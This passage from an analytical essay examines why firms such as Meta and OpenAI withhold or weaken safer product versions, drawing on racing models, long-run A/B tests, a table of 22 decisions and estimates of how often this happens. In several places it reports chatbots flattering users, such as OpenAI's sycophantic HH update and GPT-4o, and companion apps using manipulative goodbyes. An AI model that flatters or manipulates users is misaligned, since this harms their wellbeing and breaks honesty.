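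Attention from investors is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts, particularly where unions were weak. Analysts may help monitor managers in general but still push them to take risks when the firm is close to meeting a forecast. By the same reasoning, investors who asked an AI firm about harm as well as usage might make its products safer.

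### Racing

Safety work also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Researchers have modeled this competition as a race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game in which each company chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward one step at a cost, while unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps without that cost but adds to its risk of a setback. The race ends after a number of rounds that neither company knows in advance, and the leader wins a prize. Unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round whatever the rival does, so the accumulating risk is a company's only reason for caution.

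Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of developers sacrificing safety to finish first in 2016. Askell and colleagues discussed the same competition in 2019 without a formal model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to two countries. If each values its lead over the other and safety work slows progress, both do as little of that work as they can get away with.

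Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that profit-seeking firms may restrain themselves if they share a large enough risk. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

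- When it is low, racing is the stable outcome.
- In a middle range, the firms may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because each firm has too much to lose.

Slowing down is also easier when safety research moves faster and firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Whether to slow down became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities and the heads of several rival firms voiced support.

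The disaster in this model hurts both firms, so even a selfish firm has some reason to avoid it. But flattery and emotional dependence can harm many people without threatening the profits of every chatbot maker, which puts them closer to the model's low-risk case, where firms race.

Of these explanations, racing has the weakest evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It relied on theory and on evidence from other industries with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, where firms in highly competitive markets tend to invest too little in safety. Evidence about AI firms comes mostly from individual decisions. For example, in its survey on watermarks, OpenAI asked what users would do if a rival did not have one, so it was at least considering how a competitor might benefit.

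### Pressures in favor of safety

Some customers do pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to businesses, which bear costs when the model behaves unsafely. A bank whose assistant gives a customer false advice may have to compensate the customer, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such errors. Competition among the businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

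Competition had the opposite effect in New York's emissions tests, largely because of who bears the harm. Bad advice hurts the bank, while a driver whose polluting car passes its test hardly suffers from the exhaust. A firm that sells mostly to businesses should therefore have more reason to reduce false answers than one that sells companionship to consumers. But businesses won't necessarily pay to prevent harm to third parties. The main model also has only one AI provider, so it doesn't cover competition between providers.

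Liability raises *s* directly. Caskey and Ozel's comparison of states is some evidence that this matters. Among firms that just met forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where base insurance premiums were high. The comparison doesn't show whether courts and regulators could do the same for chatbots.

A firm's reputation can also suffer when its product harms people, provided that the harm can be traced to the product. People are more likely to make that connection after a dramatic failure, such as Grok generating images that undressed real women, than when users slowly lose friends or confidence. Concern for reputation can discourage safeguards too. Instagram's leaders would not test Take a Break as a default for new teenage users, partly because withdrawing it would look bad.

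Firms that neglect safety may find it harder to recruit and keep staff. Caskey and Ozel note that injuries can make recruitment harder or lead workers to demand higher pay, but only after a delay. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so this pressure may be stronger at AI firms than in most industries. But when an employee leaves over safety, as Uribe left Facebook, the firm also loses someone who would have argued for further safeguards.

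### Which mechanism explains which decision?

Different reasons would lead a firm to hold back a safer version in different ways, so how and when it does so is some evidence of its reason.

| Mechanism | What the firm would most likely do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Shelve the safeguard, or ship it only where the law requires | The firm ships it everywhere without being forced |
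| Buyers can't see safety | Drop hidden safeguards and advertise visible ones, even if few people use them | The firm invests in safeguards that nobody outside can check |
| Customers prefer leniency | Loosen or reverse a safeguard after losing users | Leniency doesn't change when rivals become more permissive |
| Staff answer for usage | Weaken a safeguard until the metric stops falling | Teams with no usage targets make the same choices |
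| Investors watch short-run results | Delay a safeguard until after a funding round or earnings report | Delays are no more common before those dates |
| Rivals race to release | Cut testing short and release early | The firm tests just as long when it has a clear lead |

Facebook's "P(Bad for the World)" experiments fit the explanation that staff are held responsible for usage, because engineers weakened the demotion until sessions stopped falling. OpenAI's text watermark and X's limits on images of real people in revealing clothing look more like the first mechanism, because both safeguards mainly protect people other than the user. Both companies applied them by default only where they had a legal reason to. Take a Break resembles a visible safeguard that few people used, though the testimony about core metrics suggests staff incentives also mattered.

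OpenAI's decision to let subscribers return to GPT-4o fits the prediction about customers who prefer the less safe product, but it also fits a sincere wish to relieve their distress. In other cases, timing could help distinguish between explanations. If an AI firm repeatedly finished safeguards before a funding round and released them just afterward, investor pressure would be a better explanation than unfinished engineering. But outsiders would need to know when the safeguards were ready, and firms rarely publish that.

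Racing may also lead a firm to release a model without testing it for some harm. For example, OpenAI released HH without testing it for sycophancy. The three-part test doesn't cover such cases, so counting only the safer versions that firms built and then withheld would miss some of the effect of commercial pressure on safety.

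## Do short tests overstate what safety costs a firm?

A firm that tests a safer version of its product for a few weeks learns how users first react to it. If users come to like it later, the lost usage may return or even turn into a gain, and a firm that holds the version back misjudges its own interest. Longer tests could correct that mistake. If the loss lasts, the firm's interest conflicts with safety, and better measurement will confirm the conflict without resolving it.

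Online platforms seldom run tests long enough to find out. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) present the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They write that a typical experiment lasts three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

### A change that breaks even after eight months

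Suppose again that Wren has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, gains 5,000 a month and loses 5% a month. It then makes its chatbot less flattering, and 2,000 subscribers (2%) cancel at once. The others gradually come to trust the chatbot more, so 4.8% cancel each month instead of 5%. After a month Wren has 98,000 × 0.952 + 5,000, or 98,296 subscribers. Repeating this calculation gives the figures for later months.

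| Months after launch | Subscribers with the old version | Subscribers with the safer version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 98,296 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 99,101 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 100,006 |
| 12 | 100,000 | 100,749 |
| 24 | 100,000 | 102,273 |

The safer version catches up after eight months. By then it has cost Wren about $169,000 in subscriptions, which Wren recovers 18 months after the launch. A manager whom investors judge by this quarter's numbers might reject the safer version even knowing this.

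A manager who has only a four-week test would almost certainly reject the safer version. If Wren gives each version to 20,000 subscribers, about 400 quickly abandon the safer one, far more than chance could explain. Its lower cancellation rate saves only about 40 subscribers in the first month. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two groups of this size by about 43, so the test can hardly measure that gain.

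Wren can't assume the gain exists, either. If the cancellation rate fell only to 4.9%, the safer version would take 14 months to catch up, and if the rate stayed at 5%, the safer version would never catch up. After four weeks, all three cases would look much the same.

### Advertising at Google and Pandora

Some of the best long experiments are about advertising. A firm that shows fewer ads faces the same problem as one that makes its product safer. It gives up revenue now and may or may not get it back as users grow happier with the product.

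Google wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads on its search page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running an A/B test for longer doesn't answer this. While one group sees more ads than the other, a difference in clicks reflects both the number of ads and any change in people's habits. Google therefore showed the groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned.

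People became more willing to click after seeing better ads and less willing after seeing worse ones. This can make a change that is profitable at first lose money later. If a page shows 20% more ads but users eventually click each ad 25% less often, total clicks fall by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked there, say that this was good for both users and the business, but they don't say how good. Their full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), suggests that other websites could show fewer ads with a "neutral, or even positive" effect on business.

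The music service Pandora ran a longer experiment and published more of its results. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising or to a control group. The group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour, and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

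The effect of the ads grew for about a year and mostly stabilized after 12 to 15 months, when it was about three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. By the end, the group with the most ads had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group, and the group with the fewest had 1% more. One additional ad an hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Most of that drop came from people listening on fewer days or leaving Pandora altogether, and about 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it.

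Unlike in Wren's example, the effect Pandora found grew without changing direction. A short test would have understated how much listeners disliked ads, and it could similarly understate how much usage or revenue a firm loses by making its product safer. If users tolerate occasional refusals in the first week but tire of them over a year, the firm will lose more than it measured.

Revenue also behaved differently from usage, because more ads led more people to buy an ad-free subscription. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening took over a year to settle but subscriptions took less than six months. A chatbot firm that depends on subscriptions might therefore need a shorter test than one that sells advertising.

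Other experiments give less reason to expect that restraint will benefit a firm. Stanford's business school describes a two-month test in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for some users. Those users gradually used the search engine less, perhaps because some of the ads had been useful. For years, Facebook has shown no news feed ads to a random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they benefited from Facebook.

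### Fewer notifications and less clickbait

Facebook's experiment with notifications is closer to a safeguard. Facebook stopped sending some users notifications unlikely to be relevant to them. At first they spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team. A test of a few weeks would have made the change look bad for usage. However, Meta chose to publish this result, and firms have more reason to publicize restraint when it benefits them.

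The result is relevant to Quiet Mode, which Instagram declined to turn on by default for younger teenagers. The loss of usage that managers feared might have faded. But Quiet Mode temporarily silences all notifications, including the ones people want, so its effect could have been quite different.

Other losses reversed when platforms improved what people saw. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In a Facebook experiment, the company removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from some users' feeds. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years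 they were less active than other users.

These results raise the possibility that Facebook made a commercial mistake when it weakened its demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world". It did so because the demotion led people to open the site less often. However, clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, and they may eventually stop visiting. Readers may like posts that are bad for the world, so seeing fewer of them may give readers no reason to visit more often.

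### How often do losses reverse?

Most of the experts at the 2026 workshop thought that losses seldom turn into gains, and that published work exaggerates such reversals because they make interesting stories. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

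More often, an effect shrinks. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users in each group, in which a page explaining an app's new features reduced page views in the first week. By the end of the third week, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. The advantage of a more engaging but less safe chatbot could fade in the same way.

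The Netflix and Microsoft results don't establish that short tests are reliable for safety, for two reasons. The workshop's experts named content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and many safeguards change content quality. Two months is also too short to detect a reversal like the one in Facebook's notification test.

The evidence may also miss some reversals because of how firms run experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end routine tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. If a safeguard loses many users in its first week, the test will therefore seldom run long enough to show whether they would come back.

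### Losses that may last

Hiding toxic posts reduced usage in an experiment that ran longer than most A/B tests. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which only observed them for the first two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, it then hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that software rated as rude or disrespectful. This lasted six weeks and removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

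These users spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 6.8% less time on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, but they saw 6% fewer ads there. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They may click on such posts out of curiosity without being glad to have seen them.

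For a platform that sells advertising, this looks like a conflict between safety and revenue, though it doesn't prove that the conflict is permanent. The experiment lasted six weeks, half the time it took to establish that YouTube's loss had reversed. The platforms' software also didn't adapt to the change, whereas a company that hid toxic posts itself could look for better ones to replace them. Some of the lost time went to rivals, as participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites, where the extension hid nothing. The loss might therefore be smaller if all platforms hid toxic posts.

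Experiments with chronological feeds, which mostly show the newest posts first rather than those people are most likely to react to, provide clearer evidence that a drop in usage can last. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on such feeds and that their usage stayed lower for months or years. Over three months in 2020, users on chronological feeds spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter began a similar experiment in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that people on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But a chronological feed isn't necessarily safer. On Facebook, it raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70%.

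A better-designed feed may lose a firm less usage or revenue. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. One group's feed gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who posted extremely often. This reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. But people can enjoy a site just as much while visiting it less, so this result doesn't show that the feed preserved usage or revenue.

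Sometimes a safeguard expected to reduce usage increases it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep, with a boost between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and usage stayed higher for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform's software registered people's reactions as a preference for celebrity videos and showed them more. A manager who expected the reminders to reduce usage would have been wrong, but the reminders kept people up later, so they weren't a safer version of the product.

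### Which chatbot safeguards might win users back?

The losses that reversed at YouTube and Facebook came from changes that improved the product for its users in ways they could eventually notice. Some chatbot safeguards meet that condition better than others.

A chatbot that loses users by answering "I don't know" has a good chance of winning them back, at least among people who check its answers or suffer from its mistakes. A companion app that replaces manipulative goodbyes with plain ones may also recover lost usage, since the manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit.

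There is less reason to expect a recovery when a firm reduces flattery, since users may never notice the benefit, and least reason when the firm makes justified refusals. Someone who wanted help with a scam has no reason to become grateful for the refusal, however long the test lasts, and a firm that measured the loss over a year might find that it had grown.

### ChatGPT's growth after GPT-5

ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users after OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default in August 2025. It had 800 million weekly users that October, 900 million in February 2026, and a billion five months later (문, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 2026). By early November it had 1.2 billion, an OpenAI manager said in an interview reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

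The same history can support either the conclusion that the safer default hurt OpenAI's business or the conclusion that it did not. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was seven months late. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, which many users complained about. It also attributes the slowdown to competition from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

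Neither conclusion is justified, because too much else changed and no comparison group kept the old default. Within months, OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o for subscribers, loosened some of ChatGPT's restrictions and replaced GPT-5 with newer models. Its rivals also improved.

A real loss could easily go unnoticed in figures this large. If the safer default had permanently driven away 2% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, OpenAI would have lost 16 million people. Between October and February, ChatGPT added about 25 million weekly users a month, enough to offset that loss within three weeks.

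OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The average may rise because people find ChatGPT more useful, or because light users leave. Suppose five people send two messages a day and five send six, for an average of four. If the first five quit, the average rises by 50% to six, although nobody sends more messages. Even if individuals did send more, that wouldn't show whether they would have used a more flattering model more still.

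OpenAI could learn much more by randomly keeping a small share of users on an older version for a year, as Pandora did with its ads. This would be harder with a chatbot, because OpenAI updates its models so often that the old version would soon fall behind in ways unrelated to safety. Keeping people on a model the firm believes is more harmful would also be hard to defend. A firm could avoid the first problem by testing a single safeguard, such as a break reminder, and giving both groups all other updates. It could reduce the second by starting with a safeguard whose benefit is still in doubt.

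## How common is it for firms to hold back safer versions?

Outsiders can't observe how often firms hold back safer versions, so any estimate has to start from the decisions that have become public. The table below lists 22 decisions in which a firm may have held back a safer version. Three of its columns show how strong the evidence is that each decision meets the conditions of the three-part test. "Yes" means documents, testimony or the firm's own account support the condition well. "Unproved" covers anything from a reasonable suspicion to no evidence.

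| Decision | Form | Safer version | Loss | Influence | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the HH update, 2025 | Reverse | Unproved | Yes | Yes | Company's admission | Withdrawn within days |
| OpenAI goes back only as far as GG, 2025 | Delay | Probably | Probably | Probably | Newspaper report, source not given | Less flattering default that August |
| OpenAI gives subscribers GPT-4o back, 2025 | Reverse | Yes | Probably | Unproved | Company's actions, outside tests | Retired in February 2026 |
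| OpenAI loosens ChatGPT's restrictions, 2025 | Reverse | Unproved | Yes | Probably | Four employees | Looser limits, some new safeguards |
| OpenAI ends automatic routing, 2025 | Reverse | Unproved | Probably | Unproved | One anonymous source | Kept for Plus and Pro |
| OpenAI withholds its text watermark, from 2023 | Shelve | Probably | Yes | Probably | Internal documents, as reported | Default in the EU from October 2026 |
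| Luka restores the older Replika, 2023 | Reverse | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Company statements | Available to earlier users |
| Character.AI keeps open-ended chat for minors until 2025 | Delay | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Timing and allegations | Ended in November 2025 |
| Meta refuses parental controls for AI companions, 2024 | Delay | Yes | Unproved | Unproved | Staff messages | Announced in October 2025 |
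| xAI drops a rule against sexual training material, 2025 | Reverse | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Anonymous former staff | Limits on images in 2026 |
| X restricts images of real people only where they are illegal, 2026 | Weaken | Yes | Unproved | Unproved | Company's announcement | No such limit in the US |
| Anthropic waits for cheaper filters, 2025 | Delay | Unproved | Yes | Yes | Company's own papers | Deployed in May 2025 |
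| Facebook softens "P(Bad for the World)", 2020 | Weaken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal posts | Weaker version approved |
| Facebook cuts Sparing Sharing by 80% | Weaken | Probably | Unproved | Unproved | Insiders' accounts | Weaker version approved |
| Facebook vetoes false-news alerts, 2020 | Shelve | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Insiders, disputed | Vetoed |
| Facebook restricts a tool against hateful comments, 2020 | Weaken | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Insiders, disputed | Limited use |
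| Instagram postpones private accounts for teenagers, 2020 | Delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal documents, quoted by plaintiffs | Default for all teenagers in 2024 |
| Instagram is slow to blur nude images in messages | Delay | Probably | Unproved | Unproved | Deposition | Began in April 2024 |
| Instagram hides like counts only on request, 2021 | Make optional | Probably | Yes | Probably | Internal documents | Under 1% of users turned it on |
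| Instagram lifts its ban on surgery filters, 2020 | Reverse | Probably | Probably | Probably | Internal documents | Allowed but not promoted |
| Instagram leaves Take a Break optional, 2021 | Make optional | Probably | Yes | Yes | Sworn testimony | Default for teenagers in 2024 |
| Instagram leaves Quiet Mode optional, 2023 | Make optional | Probably | Probably | Probably | Sworn testimony | Under 9% adoption |

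Only the softened "P(Bad for the World)" demotion and the postponed private accounts clearly meet all three conditions. Another six decisions probably do. Of these eight, six concern Facebook or Instagram and two concern AI (OpenAI's return to GG and its text watermark). The other 14 each have at least one unproved condition, though new evidence could strengthen the case for some of them.

Developers also chose the safer version despite its drawbacks in several cases, including Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills and Anthropic's biology block. Comparing the number of those cases with the number in the table wouldn't show how often firms hold back safer versions, because companies announced most of the safer choices themselves, while insiders or courts exposed many of the cases in the table.

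### How decisions become public

Meta made 11 of the 22 decisions and OpenAI made six. Leaks and lawsuits may have exposed more of these two firms' decisions, which would explain the counts at least as well as worse conduct would. None of the decisions are Google's, although Gemini is one of ChatGPT's main rivals. Outsiders can't tell whether Google held back safer versions less often or just kept its decisions private.

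Meta's record suggests that forced disclosure can add a lot to what the public knows. Reporters and researchers had used leaks, interviews and internal documents to describe six of the company's 11 known decisions to delay or withhold safer versions of its products. The other five came out mainly through lawsuits over harm to children, which weren't aimed at uncovering decisions that affected only adults.

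Corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing them than the obvious watchdogs, such as auditors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could be rewarded for doing so.

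When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under sudden scrutiny. The misconduct that emerged suggests that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. The share is probably smaller for cases where AI firms hold back safer versions of their products. Holding one back is usually legal, so an employee who reveals it can rarely expect a reward and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

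More insiders may now be speaking out. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, identified 16 cases in about a year in which insiders anonymously disclosed safety concerns through journalists. Those concerns cover much more than decisions to hold back safer versions, and anonymous accounts are weak evidence of why a firm made a decision.

According to Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, many of these employees, who handle abuse and other harms on online platforms, doubt that publicity would change anything. Some also believe their work succeeds largely because they keep their arguments out of the press. If they are right, the public record also misses safeguards that staff privately persuaded managers to ship, so firms seem to refuse safeguards more often than they do.

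Some of these decisions are also easier for outsiders to detect than others. Users notice when a chatbot's personality changes back, and they may ask why a safeguard took years to arrive. When a firm shelves a model, users see no change. Outsiders are even less likely to hear of a safeguard that an engineer never proposed, expecting managers to reject it.

### From known decisions to a total

If one in ten of these decisions becomes public, there are ten decisions for every known case. The table applies this multiplier to the eight known decisions that clearly or probably meet the test, and separately to the two of them that concern AI.

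| Share that becomes public | Implied total | Implied total for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 16 | 4 |
| One in ten | 80 | 20 |
| One in fifty | 400 | 100 |

Chance widens these ranges. If one decision in ten becomes public, a true total of about 35 to 160 could easily produce eight known cases. This assumes that decisions come to light independently, but a single lawsuit exposed several of Instagram's at once, so the real range is wider.

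Probably fewer than half of AI developers' decisions to hold back safer versions become public, since courts have seen few of these companies' internal records and even fraud seems to come to light less than half the time. We can't rule out a share as low as one in fifty. We know of eight such decisions, so the total is probably in the dozens and possibly in the hundreds.

Turning the total into a rate requires knowing how many safety changes firms considered. If they considered 1,000, the 80 held back for commercial reasons would be 8% of them. If they considered 10,000, it would be 0.8%. Combining these two guesses with the range in the table gives rates from 0.16% to 40%.

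### Counting the changes that firms ship

Two reports by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, come closest to providing a denominator. Posos Devrani (2026) compares them in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*. The first counted 128 child-safety and privacy changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2017 and 2024. The firms made 42 of these in 2021, the year a British code on children's privacy came into force. The second counted 108 changes at 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026.

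These counts allow a very rough estimate for Meta. Five of the eight decisions that clearly or probably meet the test concern Instagram, and all five date from the period of Wood's first report. If Meta made between a quarter and a half of the 128 changes (32 to 64), and no other decisions remain hidden, it held back between 7% (5 of 69) and 14% (5 of 37) of the combined total of changes made and withheld. If five more decisions remain hidden, the range is 14% to 24%.

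The best estimate the evidence allows is between 7% and 24%, and it is a poor one. Meta's share of the 128 changes is a guess. The count leaves out safety changes that Meta shipped without announcing, such as adjustments to ranking, and including them would lower the rate. It also includes privacy changes that may not have reduced usage, so the rate among safeguards that do reduce usage could be much higher. Some features may count as both released and held back. Take a Break, for example, was a new safeguard, but Instagram held it back by leaving it optional. The estimate doesn't cover AI developers, and nobody has a comparable count for them.

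Companies have given researchers little help. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* explains that the second count relied on public announcements and policies, as well as direct requests that only five platforms answered. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) covers a larger set of announcements, 352 press releases and blog posts from four platforms, but it has the same limitation because firms don't announce safeguards they rejected. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of nine AI companies completed the survey for an industry safety index.

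By Wood's count, about half of the safeguard changes at the four large companies in the first period were defaults. In the second, the largest category was tools that users or parents must turn on. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) notes that there is little independently audited evidence on how many people use these tools or how well they work.

5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* treats the four companies' shift to other measures as a retreat that leaves profitable but risky defaults in place. 5Rights campaigns for stricter rules. Posos Devrani suggests, more charitably, that the companies may already have introduced the main defaults before moving on. At the remaining platforms, defaults were still the most common change.

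A feature that a firm has announced may also fail to reach users. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports that 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube failed an independent audit. Researchers used accounts with teenagers' and adults' birth dates to check whether each feature worked and whether a child could realistically find it. They couldn't trigger nine of the features at all and counted those as missing, according to Egypt Independent. A feature hidden deep in a menu has much the same effect as an optional one that nobody hears about. But the audit doesn't establish motive, and a broken feature may be an ordinary software fault.

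### What employees report

Staff could give a better estimate of how many safety changes firms consider, since they know which proposals failed. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in industry or civil society. One participant claimed that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement". That is too sweeping, since Facebook found that sending fewer notifications eventually raised usage, but it suggests what some staff expected when they proposed a change. Another participant said that when they asked colleagues to adopt safety practices, they were told, "We basically only care about numbers."

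Other participants described obstacles that had little to do with revenue. Wrongly deleting a post causes immediate complaints, while the harm from leaving posts up builds slowly and is hard to measure. One participant thought this creates a bias toward doing nothing, which is easier to justify in the short term.

Evans (2025), in *Advancing Trust & Safety*, likewise found that safety staff had to argue repeatedly for the same standards. Evans, who has worked for TikTok, drew on testimony from current and former staff, including whistleblowers. People with bad experiences have more reason to contribute to such a report, and neither Evans nor Blackwell counted how many proposals succeeded.

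A survey for the UK government found that 65% of organizations involved trust and safety staff when developing a product idea, and 52% did so at the design phase. These staff may not have had the power to stop a launch, but their involvement suggests that many firms consider safety before they have a finished product to protect.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people in product roles about using generative AI responsibly. About 77% said that they or their team were unclear about what responsibility meant, while 37% cited a lack of incentives. These figures are rough, because 27% also said they faced no challenges, so some people must have given contradictory answers. Most respondents worked outside the technology industry, and many may only have used AI tools made by others.

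In interviews for the same study, some product managers assumed that another team had already checked for harm. One said that promotions depended on shipping products, so a safety concern that stopped a launch could hurt someone's career. These accounts suggest that staff incentives matter, but they also show how a firm can neglect safety without anyone weighing a safer version against the usage or revenue it might lose.

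No published survey of staff at AI developers measures how often a metric blocked a safety change. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes a government-commissioned report in which workers expressed serious safety concerns, but those concerns don't show how often firms made such decisions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) called for large surveys of AI ethics staff, and the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports plans for a larger survey of engineers. AIWI has invited staff at six leading AI developers to take an anonymous survey on obstacles to raising concerns and on how firms evaluate them. The survey doesn't compare companies, so it won't show which ones hold back safer versions most.

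A better survey would ask each person about the last five safety changes they worked on: whether a test showed a benefit, whether it showed a loss, and what happened next. This would keep people from describing only the rejected changes they remember best.

### How quickly companies withdraw harmful medicines

Unlike for AI, researchers can calculate a rate for medicine because regulators publish lists of the drugs they approve. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canada's records, found that of 528 new active substances approved from 1990 to 2009, 22 (4.2%) later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

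*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the median time from the first reported adverse reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years for all drugs and three for those launched after 1960. Some known delays to safeguards are about as long. Instagram took about five years to make private accounts the default for all teenagers and about three to turn on Take a Break for them by default. OpenAI's text watermark reached users about three years after the tool was ready.

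Delays this long aren't by themselves evidence of a commercial motive. The first report of an adverse reaction may involve only one patient, and investigators need time to establish whether the drug caused it and whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. Instagram's researchers had to answer similar questions about private accounts. The growth team's forecast and objection distinguish that case, rather than the five-year delay.

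Both sets of delays also leave out the worst cases: harmful drugs that are still on sale and safeguards that never ship. These cases have no withdrawal or launch date, so they can't lengthen the median delay.

Countries did not withdraw drugs consistently, even after reports of deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 drugs withdrawn after such reports. Only 26 (27%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 16 remained on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. OpenAI's watermark in the EU and X's limits on images follow a similar pattern. Differences between national laws can produce this pattern even when everyone has the same evidence of harm.

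### Telling a commercial motive from other reasons

Firms leave safety changes unshipped for many reasons, and several can apply at once. Each predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence for a motive to protect usage |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Reviewers find that the safeguard often flags harmless content | Managers accept similar error rates in changes that raise usage |
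| Over-refusal | Extra refusals fall mostly on harmless requests | The firm also rejects a version with no extra harmless refusals |
| Weak effect | A large test finds little reduction in harm | The firm requires stronger proof than it does for other changes |
| Political worry | Objections depend on which party or publishers would lose reach | Politically neutral changes fail when they lower usage |
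| Respect for user choice | The firm asks everyone to choose and makes the setting easy to find | The firm decides for users when that raises usage |
| Serving cost | The safeguard ships once computing becomes cheaper | It stays unshipped after its cost has fallen |

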